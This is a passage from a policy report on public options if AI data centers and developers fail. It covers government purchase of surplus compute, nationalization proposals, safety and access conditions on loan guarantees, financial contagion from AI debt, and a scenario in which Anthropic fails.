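Ramzanali warns government bidders not to push up the price, but that is hard to avoid. In the earlier example, a hyperscaler would pay up to $5 billion and the next private bidder only $3.5 billion. Without the government, the hyperscaler would win for just over $3.5 billion. If the government outbid it, the price would rise to just over $5 billion and the lenders would get $1.5 billion more, which would make the purchase a partial rescue. If the government dropped out at $4.9 billion, the lenders would still gain $1.4 billion, though the hyperscaler would pay it. The best safeguard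 may be to set a maximum bid in advance, based on what public users need and the cost of renting the same computing elsewhere.

### What the machines would cost to run

After buying the $10 billion data center, the government would also have to pay to run it. If the site used 200 megawatts around the clock, electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour would cost about $123 million a year. A staff of 150 might cost another $30 million, and repairs, insurance and network connections $150 million, for a total of roughly $300 million a year.

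Replacing the chips would cost far more, an average of $1 billion a year for $6 billion worth of chips that last six years. Without that money, the public cloud would start with cheap older chips and gradually become less useful to researchers who need the newest ones. Older chips would still be good enough for a lot of scientific work and for running smaller models.

The task force that designed the NAIRR estimated in 2023 that the program would need $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. A single large data center would cost more than the full $2.6 billion to buy, and running it would take about 70% of the yearly budget, not counting replacement chips. Smaller sites would fit the budget better. At the same prices, a data center one-tenth the size would cost $360 million to buy and $30 million a year to run. The government could also charge businesses for spare capacity,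 though it would then compete with private clouds that were already short of customers.

Ramzanali mentions a cheaper option: companies could lease surplus computing to government-owned systems. This would save the government from owning chips that lose value, but only if it paid a market price. He worries that long-term contracts in which the government overpays for a service could become a "slow bailout".

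### Turning failed AI developers into public utilities

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the progressive think tank New Consensus, would have the government take over AI developers as well as data centers. A council of federal regulators would identify companies that hospitals, banks, power grids or government agencies could not easily replace. If one of these companies were about to fail, a new federal agency would take control, remove the management and keep the services running.

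A failed AI developer would become a public research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A failed cloud company would join a National Research Cloud that charges businesses full price and gives researchers and small companies a discount. New Consensus compares the whole plan to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the federal government created in the 1930s to bring electricity and industry to a poor region.

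New Consensus argues that ordinary bankruptcy does not suit AI developers. A court might sell a company's model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, to a foreign rival, or sell its users' private conversations to a data broker. A sudden shutdown could disrupt a hospital, and a sale to a hyperscaler would leave fewer competitors. These are real risks, but existing law covers some of them. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating, the government can block many foreign purchases, and a bankruptcy court can appoint someone to review a sale of personal data. New Consensus's plan would help most where a company has no private buyer and its customers cannot switch quickly. The new agency it proposes could also stop a failing company from deleting its models.

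New Consensus wants the government to pay only for proven assets. Its price formula adds the current resale value of a company's equipment to the value of any patents and software that have already earned revenue, then subtracts the company's debts. The formula excludes brand value and expected future growth.

For example, a failed developer might have equipment worth $8 billion and proven software worth $4 billion, but owe $20 billion. The formula gives

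$8 billion + $4 billion − $20 billion = −$8 billion,

so the shareholders would get nothing.

The lenders could do much better, because the plan has the government take over the company's senior debt, which is repaid before its other debts. If $15 billion of the $20 billion is senior, the government would owe $15 billion and receive assets worth $12 billion. The senior lenders would avoid a loss of at least $3 billion. This part of the plan would rescue lenders, although New Consensus presents the plan as an alternative to bailouts. Lenders who knew about the rule would also charge designated companies less and worry less about how the companies spent the money. New Consensus could solve this by having the government pay senior lenders only what the assets are worth.

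Courts might also reject the price formula. The Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, and courts usually base that compensation on market value, which New Consensus would forbid. Shareholders of a company that was only "likely to fail" would have the strongest case, since they could argue that it might have recovered.

New Consensus says the plan would cost taxpayers nothing, because a tax on advanced chips and large training runs, along with premiums from the designated companies, would fill a fund in advance. It doesn't estimate how much the tax and premiums would raise. If a crash came before the fund was full, the Treasury would have to lend it money, and higher premiums afterward would hurt the companies that had survived. The estimate for the part of the plan that covers banks looks far too high. New Consensus expects a 0.05% charge on the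 largest banks' deposits to raise $15–20 billion a year, which would require $30–40 trillion of deposits, but all American banks together hold roughly $20 trillion.

Even a cheap takeover might not preserve what made the company valuable. The plan forbids mass layoffs and allows salaries close to private-sector pay, but it replaces stock options with smaller rewards. The agency could keep the model weights and machines, but it could not stop researchers from leaving for a competitor.

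### China's surplus computing

China has already had to decide what to do with overbuilt data centers. Local governments backed a wave of construction after ChatGPT's success, and in March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. Many sites were in remote regions with cheap power, which suits training AI models but not services that must answer users quickly. Some of the investors had little experience running data centers.

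In July 2025, Reuters reported that China's industry ministry was working with the three state-owned telecoms companies to link data centers into a national network and sell their surplus computing power through a common platform. The government wanted common standards for the connections by 2028. It also tightened approval of new projects after many data centers were running at only 20–30% of capacity.

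Unlike Ramzanali's plan, China's would mainly help existing owners, many of which already had state backing, find customers. The plan would not cancel their debts or reduce network delays to badly located sites. The network also has to combine chips from different makers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, which need different software.

Pooling could raise income without restoring profits. If a data center doubled its use from 25% to 50% of capacity but the extra supply pushed prices down by 40%, its revenue would rise by only 20%. Private clouds that were already busy would lose 40% of their revenue. An American public cloud that sold to businesses in a glut would also push down its private competitors' prices, and some of them might then need a rescue too. Reserving the machines for researchers and government work would reduce that risk, but taxpayers would have to cover more of the cost.

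## The case for support with safety, security and access conditions

A government that supports AI infrastructure can ask for promises in return instead of shares or machines. It might guarantee a data center's debt on condition that the AI developer using the site protects its models from theft, lets outsiders test them and gives researchers some of the computing power. Supporters of this approach think public money could buy protections that Congress has not written into law.

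### Who wants conditions, and on what terms

The Institute for Progress argues that competition leads AI developers to spend too little on security, although the public would also suffer if a rival power stole a powerful model. A company that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers could fall behind rivals that spent less. The institute's Special Compute Zones would correct this by tying federal help to security. If good security cost a developer $80 million a year and brought in no customers, help worth $100 million a year would make it worthwhile.

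Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, cares more about access. Writing for Brookings in November 2025, he recalled that the railroad subsidies of the 1860s did not protect ordinary customers. Farmers in a town with one railroad could pay twice as much per unit to ship goods a short distance as others paid to ship farther on a route with competing lines. Congress did not ban such discrimination until 1887. Wheeler wants publicly backed computing to be open to all customers on fair terms from the start.

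The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes the most demanding list of conditions. The institute would attach them to existing support, including tax breaks, and says nobody should use them to justify new funding. It would cap executives' pay at $5 million until Congress regulates data centers thoroughly, and would ban gas and nuclear power at supported sites. Many companies would probably refuse support on these terms, which might suit the institute, since it would rather end the support.

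Supporters of conditions also disagree about what the public should get. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* would reserve data centers on federal land for public research and ban defense work there. The Institute for Progress wants the government to support data centers partly because the armed forces will need the models.

Some reformers see a crash as the best time to act. Ramzanali told Hendrix that it would be a significant policy opportunity, and he wants policies ready beforehand. Some AI safety campaigners also see an opportunity, because developers short of money and political influence might accept limits they would fight today. But officials would be in a hurry, and a hastily written contract is likely to have gaps.

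A law would usually be better than a condition because it would bind every developer, not only the companies that take the money. After a crash, those might be the weakest companies, while a rich hyperscaler could carry on as before. The argument for conditions is strongest if Congress is willing to fund AI infrastructure but not to regulate AI.

### Executive Order 14141

The closest American precedent is an order that President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, which offered companies land instead of money. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites they could lease for data centers capable of training the most advanced models. Companies would pay all the costs, including market rent, and agencies would speed up their permits.

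President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, which also directed the Commerce Department to offer loans and guarantees. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), contains nothing about testing models or protecting their weights.

| Subject | What Biden's order required of companies | What followed |
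|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Meet federal standards for cyber and physical security | No requirement in Trump's order |
| Model testing | Sign an agreement with the federal AI Safety Institute on evaluating models | No requirement in Trump's order |
| Investors | Report who they are, and limit the role of any that officials consider a security risk | At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a ban on "entities of concern" and disclosure of foreign connections |
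| Costs | Pay for construction, grid upgrades and eventual removal | Much the same |
| Power | Match the site's use, hour by hour, with new clean power | At Savannah River, South Carolina, gas at first and nuclear power later |

Biden's order was weaker than it looked. The testing agreement would only "facilitate" evaluations, so a company could have released a model before anyone finished testing it. The order called for penalties if companies failed to protect their hardware, but it set no amounts and left the rules to the departments.

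No Energy Department lease ever contained these terms. When Trump revoked the order, the department had asked for information about 16 possible sites but had not invited bids. It named four sites the next day and asked for proposals that autumn, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. In July 2026, the NNSA, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center at Savannah River, but it had not yet awarded the lease (NNSA, 2026).

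A president can revoke an order alone, but changing the terms of a signed lease or guarantee requires both sides to agree. Biden gave the departments their instructions only in his final week. If they had signed leases earlier in his final year, his conditions might have lasted longer, although a later administration could still have chosen not to enforce them.

### What each condition would require

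A developer would protect its model weights by meeting named security standards and letting government specialists try to break in. The Institute for Progress suggests standards including the Defense Department's strictest certification for contractors and the "high" security level for federal cloud services. It warns that existing standards do not fully protect AI data centers against the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wants intelligence and defense agencies to test the defenses regularly. The tests have to measure precautions because copying a model leaves the original in place, and the company may never notice the theft. A company that failed could get 60 days to fix the problem and then face a fine.

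Outside testing before release would build on a voluntary system. A 2026 executive order asks developers to share certain models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models this covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

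A funding contract could make this sharing compulsory, with a fine for every model that a company released too early. The testers would know when they got access, and they could compare the files' digital fingerprints to confirm the company released the version they had tested. The contract would also have to specify who decides what to do if the tests find a danger. A rule about releases would not cover models that a developer uses only inside the company.

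Incident reporting is harder to check, because the company often holds the only evidence. A 2025 California law already gives large developers 15 days to report certain serious safety incidents to the state. A federal contract could set a shorter deadline and cover attempted thefts. The AI Now Institute does not accept companies' own statements as proof that they have kept their promises, but here the agency may have little other evidence. The agency could require detailed computer logs, audit a sample of them and protect employees who speak up. It should fine companies for hiding incidents but never for reporting them, because companies that expect to be fined for reporting will stop looking for incidents.

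A developer could also promise to tell the government before it starts a large training run. Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Data center operators can see runs of this size. If a campus has 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second, reaching the threshold takes

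10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days with every chip in use. Inspectors could compare the company's reports with its records of chip use and electricity, and fine it for each run it failed to report. They could still miss a run spread over several sites, and the threshold would need regular review, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer calculations.

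Reserved computing would give university researchers or small companies a fixed share of the machines. The federal government has asked for less of this over time. Biden's order required companies to plan how to offer startups any capacity they weren't using to train advanced models, though there might have been none. Three months later, the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) asked only whether sharing computing with researchers would be possible. By September, bidders for the Idaho site could choose whether to discuss it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

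A firm promise would be easy to check from usage records, and a company that fell short could provide the missing hours later. Wheeler's rule of equal treatment would add little at a campus with one tenant but would matter more at a cloud company with many customers, where regulators could compare prices and waiting times.

Limits on foreign sales would stop a company from selling chips, model weights or control of the business to a hostile buyer. Existing law covers much of this, so a contract would be most useful for cases such as a small foreign investment or a foreign customer that rents the chips over the internet. The agency could check ownership records and customer lists. The AI Now Institute notes that under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories, a company that does banned research with certain foreign entities may have to return all its federal money. With a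 guarantee, the government has not paid the company any money it could take back, so the contract would have to set the penalty as a specific sum.

A limit on dividends and share buybacks keeps cash in the business, where it can repay debt. The limit has to cover all of a company's money, because otherwise the company can spend the public money on construction and use the cash it saves to buy back shares. The AI Now Institute gives the example of BAE Systems, a defense company that won one of the first CHIPS awards, worth $35 million, after authorizing $1.9 billion of buybacks in 2023. Accountants can easily check compliance, and the obvious penalty is to make the owners return the cash with interest.

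Protecting electricity customers has had the most support across administrations. Biden's order made companies pay for any grid upgrades, and NNSA wants the Savannah River project to generate its own power so that it does not raise other customers' bills. The AI Now Institute would make data centers pay all the costs of serving them, with audited utility bills as proof.

A data center that closes early poses the biggest risk. If a utility builds a $1 billion power line and plans to recover the cost evenly over 20 years, a customer that closes after eight years leaves $600 million unpaid. A promise to pay is worth little if the customer is bankrupt by then, so the customer should provide a deposit or bank guarantee at the start.

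### When the borrower does not build the models

The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) or a neocloud. An SPV trains no models, so its promise to have them tested would have no effect.

The SPV could put the conditions in its lease with the developer, but it would have little reason to enforce them, because its strongest sanction would be to end the lease and it needs the rent to repay its lenders. There may also be another company between the SPV and the developer. *AI and the American Dream*, Myers West's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, listed OpenAI's commitments to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle and $250 billion from Microsoft. If the government guaranteed an SPV that leased its campus to Oracle, the conditions would bind OpenAI only if Oracle's contract with OpenAI included them too.

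Government contracts already pass obligations down in this way. A clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) covers work under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI in science. It makes each national laboratory that wins funding include the same requirements in its agreements with everyone it pays. For a data center, the agency should also have the developer sign an agreement directly with the government. The agency could then fine the developer without asking the SPV to act or affecting the rent. If the tenant is a subsidiary with few assets, its parent company should guarantee payment of the fines.

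A private guarantor has already imposed a condition on a tenant. Nvidia agreed to guarantee $105 billion for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026). Nvidia had earlier considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). But the equipment condition is unusually simple, because it covers only the Ohio campus and anyone allowed inside can see whose chips are in the racks.

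Safety conditions are less useful if they apply only to the site that receives support. A developer might keep copies of the same model at ten sites, and a thief would attack the one with the weakest security. The AI Now Institute wants limits to apply to the parent company and all its affiliates, SPVs and joint ventures. This would stop a hyperscaler from avoiding a limit by dividing a project among several companies, but it could miss a developer that rents the campus and owns no part of it.

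Biden's testing condition suggests a better approach. It covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site. A guarantee could go further and require the developer to protect any such model wherever it is kept. The developer might avoid this requirement by keeping its best models off the site, but it would then have less use for an expensive building.

### What the law allows

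An agency can set only conditions that its legal powers support. The Energy Department leases much of its land under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Courts usually defer to the department's view of what it needs under that power, according to the Institute for Progress, but expect a clear connection to the act's purposes, which mainly concern nuclear materials and facilities. The department could easily justify requiring strong security at a data center beside a nuclear laboratory, but it would have more trouble justifying chatbot tests as a condition of the same lease.

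Title III of the Defense Production Act offers a better basis for requiring recipients to protect model weights, because its purpose is national defense. A requirement to provide free computing for university biologists has a weaker connection to defense. Security conditions also have a precedent in the federal smart-grid grants of 2009, which required every recipient to have a cybersecurity plan. Limits on dividends are easy to defend too, since they make repayment more likely.

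Congress has much more freedom to set conditions than the executive branch does. The AI Now Institute points out that the Constitution gives Congress full power over federal land, so it can decide who may use the land and on what terms. Congress can also write conditions into the law that funds a guarantee. Putting them in law would settle most arguments about an agency's powers, and a later president could not remove them by revoking an order.

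Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government, including Congress, generally cannot make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups fighting HIV with federal money adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide which activities to fund, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the funded program.

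This doctrine probably poses little threat to conditions on security, electricity bills or dividends, which restrict no obvious constitutional right. Requiring tests before a model's release is legally riskier, because a developer could argue that publishing a model is speech and that the government may not delay it as a condition of a loan guarantee. Courts have not settled that question. A condition limited to models that use the guaranteed campus would be legally safer than one covering everything the company publishes, but it would protect the public less.

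Contract law also restricts fines. American courts may refuse to enforce an agreed payment if it is far larger than a reasonable estimate of the harm. The harm from a late safety test is very hard to estimate, so Congress should set the largest fines by statute.

### A term sheet for a $10 billion guarantee

Suppose an SPV builds a $12 billion campus with $2 billion from its owners and $10 billion in guaranteed loans, and rents all of it to a single AI developer. The developer signs a direct agreement with the government and provides a $500 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the agency on demand. Suppose also that Congress has authorized the fines. The figures are illustrative.

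| Covenant | Test | First breach | Further breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer protects the weights of every model that it runs at the campus | Yearly certification and surprise break-in attempts by a government team | 60 days to fix the fault, then a $200 million fine | $200 million every six months, and an outside security firm controls access at the developer's expense |
| The developer gives federal testers those models 30 days before release | Access records, release dates and digital fingerprints of the files | $250 million fine | $500 million for each model, and testing starts 60 days before release |
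| Public researchers get 5% of the computing | Audit of usage records every three months | Missing hours made up within six months | A fine of twice the market price of the missing hours |
| The SPV's owners take no cash out until it holds a reserve equal to a year of loan payments, about $1 billion | Audited accounts | Owners return the money with interest | All spare cash stays in the SPV for two years |

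The developer has to find the deal worthwhile. If the guarantee cuts the interest rate from 9% to 5.5%, it saves $350 million a year, or $300 million after an annual fee of 0.5% ($50 million). The lease must pass this saving on to the developer through lower rent, because the developer bears most of the cost of the conditions. Security might cost it $80 million a year and testing $20 million. Giving up 5% of the campus would cost another $100 million a year if the whole campus could earn $2 billion. The developer would still be $100 million a year better off.

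If the government reserved 15% of the computing instead, the conditions would cost $400 million a year, and a developer whose landlord could borrow privately would refuse. But in a glut, reserved computing would cost much less, because the developer might not have sold those hours anyway.

The expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, also has to be larger than the gain from cheating. Suppose a developer saves $80 million a year by neglecting security, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it. A $100 million fine would have an expected cost of only $50 million, so the developer would still profit from cheating. A $200 million fine would raise the expected cost to $100 million, so the developer would do better to keep its promise.

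An early release is nearly certain to be discovered, so a $250 million fine would deter a developer that expected to gain $200 million from it, but not one that expected to gain $1 billion. The fine for the most successful companies should therefore be a share of revenue.

Lenders face no penalty in any of these cases. If a failed security test could cancel the guarantee, they would charge for that risk, and much of the saving that pays for the conditions would disappear.

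### Why the government would rarely demand its money back

Loan contracts usually allow a harsher penalty, called acceleration, which makes the whole debt due immediately after a serious breach. A guarantor can negotiate the right to demand it. The threat is believable if the borrower is financially strong, because the borrower can then refinance at 9%, losing the $300 million a year that the guarantee was saving it, while taxpayers lose nothing.

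A weak borrower can't find a new loan, so the demand would cause the default that the government had insured against. The government would have to pay the lenders $10 billion. If it recovered 40%, it would lose $6 billion. If it ignored the breach, the borrower might have a 50% chance of surviving, which would make the expected loss

50% × $6 billion = $3 billion.

Demanding repayment therefore costs taxpayers an extra $3 billion on average. Officials would have to believe that enforcing one promise was worth that much, and they would be blamed for the bankruptcy. The penalty would also fall on the SPV's owners, who may have had no way to control the developer. Because the borrower knows all this, it can expect a waiver.

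Officials may become willing to demand repayment once a default is almost certain. Suppose the borrower of a $10 billion loan has only a 10% chance of surviving, and a year's delay would cut the recovery from 40% to 30% as the chips age. Demanding repayment now would lose $6 billion, while waiting would lose an expected $6.3 billion (90% × $7 billion). But the government would then be acting to save money, and it would have the same reason to act if the developer had kept every promise.

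Taking fines from the letter of credit avoids this problem for a while, because the bank pays them even if the developer is short of cash. But the bank will then want the developer to repay it. A developer close to bankruptcy might be unable to do that or to replace the deposit, and once the agency had taken $500 million, there would be no money left to take.

The agency has the most leverage before the lenders pay out anything, when it can refuse the guarantee at no cost to taxpayers. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio takes effect only once financing, land, power and computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News. A government could likewise require the developer to sign the direct agreement, provide the letter of credit and pass its first security test before the guarantee begins. It could also release the loan in four parts of $2.5 billion, with a new test before each. By the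 third part, though, $5 billion of guaranteed debt would depend on a half-built campus, and refusing to continue could cost taxpayers most of that money.

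## How much harm would the failure of AI firms do?

People in the debate over public support disagree about what would happen if an AI company failed. Scherer expects investors to lose money while the machines keep running. Ramzanali thinks a crash could resemble the one in 2008, and those who favor public support on security grounds worry that the country would lose abilities it needs.

Financial harm falls on lenders, savers and workers. Strategic harm occurs if a failed developer's capabilities disappear or go to a dangerous buyer. The two need different remedies, because repaying a developer's lenders would not keep its researchers together, and a pension fund would still lose money if the government blocked a foreign sale.

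### Who holds the debt

The Federal Reserve published its first close study of AI borrowing in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. Borrowing for advanced computing made up about 31% of the year's new debt from non-financial companies with strong credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023. Publicly traded AI debt outstanding exceeded $1.1 trillion, but the Fed could not measure private credit as precisely.

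The Bank of England's figures look smaller because it counted fewer borrowers. It estimated that the hyperscalers alone would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with strong credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

The most quoted finding in the Fed's study is that seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have made promises worth more than $3 trillion, on top of roughly $800 billion of ordinary debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from company filings and found $1.14 trillion of leases that have not started, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and only $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. Nvidia's later guarantee in Ohio would raise the guarantees' share of the total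 from about 4% to about 7%.

The $3 trillion total is a poor estimate of possible losses because most of it is many years of rent and supplies that the seven companies expect to use. But developers and suppliers borrow against these contracts, so if one of the seven stopped paying, lenders to many smaller companies would lose money at the same time.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, SPVs, private credit funds and utilities. Some of that exposure is loans to very profitable companies. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed described the banking system as sound and tests these exposures every year. Much of the riskier debt belongs to life insurers, funds that buy low-rated bonds, and private lenders. Pension funds invest through some of the same private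 lenders, so the pension funds' total exposure is hard to establish.

Insurers are a particular concern because the largest life insurers have high leverage by historical standards, according to the Fed study reported in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital to absorb losses. If 5% of its assets are AI debt that loses half its value, it loses $2.5 billion, nearly a third of its capital. If the share is 15%, it loses $7.5 billion and is almost insolvent. It might then have to sell other assets quickly, which would reduce their value for everyone else who owns them.

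Private credit funds can slow a panic by limiting withdrawals, and 樊 reports that funds were already doing so in the autumn of 2026. The limits spare funds from selling loans at very low prices, but savers who need their money have to wait.

Concern in official reports grew during 2026. In January, BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) called the risks to financial stability moderate. By autumn, 87% of the 23 market contacts in a Fed survey named AI as a leading risk, up from 50% in the spring. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that banks could suffer through their links with other lenders even if they had little AI debt themselves. The Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England still considered their banks resilient, and the market fall of November 2026 did little damage outside AI shares. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also notes that rising public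 debt leaves governments less able to respond to a shock, so a large rescue would be harder to afford than in 2008.

### What would happen if Anthropic stopped paying its rent

A data center in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, shows how far one company's failure could spread. Hut 8, which owns the site, agreed to lease 245 megawatts of capacity to the neocloud Fluidstack for 15 years (Hut 8, 2025). The rent totals $7 billion, an average of $467 million a year. Anthropic will use Fluidstack's computers there to train and run its models, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center*.

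Hut 8 raised $3.25 billion for the project by selling notes secured on it. The law firm King & Spalding says Google guarantees the rent and related costs that the lease passes on to the tenant. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays Hut 8, Hut 8 pays the noteholders, and Google pays if Fluidstack can't.

If Anthropic failed five years into the lease and Fluidstack could not find another customer, Google would owe about $4.7 billion over the remaining ten years, and the noteholders would still get their money. Fluidstack might go bankrupt. Google's promise covers only the first 15 years, so Hut 8's shareholders would probably lose the renewals, which could have brought in another $10.7 billion.

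Google could easily afford $467 million a year, since its parent, Alphabet, makes more than $100 billion in annual profit. But it would face similar bills at other sites. Cape Fear Advisors counted $51.4 billion of Alphabet guarantees for other companies in mid-2026. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it would lose an investment and a big customer just as lenders called on its guarantees.

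Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, argues that Google's similar backstop for Anthropic's data center leases in Kentucky can also give Google rights to the capacity. If Google had such rights in Louisiana and could rent out the machines for $300 million a year, its loss would shrink to $167 million a year.

The loans that pay for Anthropic's chips have a weaker guarantor. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which makes the chips, backs these loans much as Google backs the data centers. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders sell the chips, and Broadcom covers any shortfall on the senior debt. For example, an SPV might owe $8 billion of senior debt and $2 billion of junior debt on chips that now sell for $2.5 billion. Broadcom would owe the senior lenders $5.5 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing.

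Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* explains that Broadcom's guarantee is less reliable than it looks because the company earns its money by selling AI chips, so it would have to pay in the same slump that cut its sales. The companies that insured mortgage-related bonds before 2008 had a similar problem.

OpenAI's contracts could spread losses further. Myers West told the Senate Banking Committee that OpenAI had made more than a trillion dollars of deals with other AI companies and chipmakers, many of which also depend on one another. Its $300 billion contract with Oracle is the most worrying. If paid over five years, Oracle would receive $60 billion a year, slightly more than its total revenue in fiscal 2025. Oracle is borrowing to build for this one customer, and it has far less other income than Google to fall back on.

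### A crash like 2001 or like 2008

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. Many went bankrupt after 2000. Ramzanali compares the dot-com and telecom bust with the 2008 financial crisis to show how much the damage can vary.

| | Bust of 2000–2002 | Crisis of 2007–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the bad investments | Shareholders, bond investors, some banks, and equipment makers that had lent to their customers | Banks and other firms that had borrowed heavily, often overnight, to buy mortgage debt |
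| Fall in US output | Less than 1% | About 4% |
| US jobs lost | About 2.7 million | Nearly 9 million |
| Wealth lost | $8.3 trillion in the stock market | $17 trillion of household wealth |
| What became of the assets | New owners ran the networks, and much unused cable found a use later | 10 million Americans lost their homes |

The mortgage crisis did more damage than the telecom bust largely because of who held the debt. An investor who bought telecom bonds with savings could absorb the loss. A bank that had borrowed $97 of every $100 it invested became insolvent after a 3% loss, and its lenders could demand their money the next morning.

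AI lending looks more like telecom lending in this respect. Many of the lenders have long-term funding, and companies have been replacing loans that were due soon with longer-term bonds. Arun, who wrote a skeptical study of data center finance for the Center for Public Enterprise in 2025, told PREA Quarterly (2026) that the wave of repayments he had feared most had receded. He still worries that the industry depends on a few companies. Researchers at the BIS also warn that if private lenders withdrew, SPVs might all draw on their bank credit lines at once.

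The size of the AI boom makes the 2001 bust a less reassuring precedent. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the build-out will average 3.63% of US output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the telecom boom. If spending on that scale fell by half, and half of the lost spending would have gone on imported equipment, the direct fall in US output would be about 0.9%, comparable to the whole 2001 recession.

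Falling share prices could do more harm than this. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. If households cut their spending by three cents for every dollar they lost, they would spend $600 billion less, a drop equal to about 2% of US output. Guaranteeing data center loans would do little to prevent this, because most of the lost wealth would be in shares.

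A crash would be more like 2008 if insurers or private lenders had borrowed much more against AI debt than regulators know. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that the opacity of these deals can make sell-offs worse because investors cannot tell where the risk lies. That is a good reason to make lenders disclose their exposure now, while the problem is still easy to fix.

### Anthropic's accounts and the value of AI

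Evidence from late 2026 further weakens Scherer's claims that AI companies have no clear path to profit and that generative AI is of little use in security.

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion that quarter from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

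Customers are unlikely to spend $17 billion in three months on something they find useless, but some are having doubts. Myers West told senators that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and that its chief operating officer found the cost increasingly hard to justify.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason for caution. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost $89.5 billion a year, which is more than its current revenue. But revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and one more quarter like that would raise the annual figure to $100 billion. Whether Anthropic is solvent therefore depends on how long it keeps growing, and an official who had to judge its solvency during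 a crash could not be sure.

The evidence on security is stronger. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says there is no immediate threat to the public. Neither company has named the algorithms or published its methods. Any government would want such models and want to keep them from its rivals.

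The United States may not need both companies. Each made its discovery separately, so the country would still have had this ability if either one had gone bankrupt a month earlier.

### Who could take over a failed developer

Researchers can move to another company quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire the staff, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer. But both cases happened during a boom, and in a crash competitors might be laying off their own researchers, and some of the failed company's staff might leave AI.

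A model is a set of files, so a buyer can copy it in hours. Running it for millions of users is harder, because engineers write much of the software for particular chips, and a buyer that uses different chips might need months to adapt it. Taking over the failed company's computing contracts and staff would be quicker.

Customers also need time to switch to another company's model. A programmer can do it in an afternoon, but a hospital or bank may need months to test a new model. The government would therefore have to worry more about a few essential users going without a model for several months than about losing the technology forever.

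All of this assumes that someone is willing and able to buy a failed developer. Sacks expected other developers to take a failed one's place, but a fall in demand for AI could ruin several at once. Hyperscalers would then be the most likely buyers. If two of five developers failed and hyperscalers among the other three bought them, their services could survive, but only three companies would be left to compete.

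### Dangerous buyers and lost safety research

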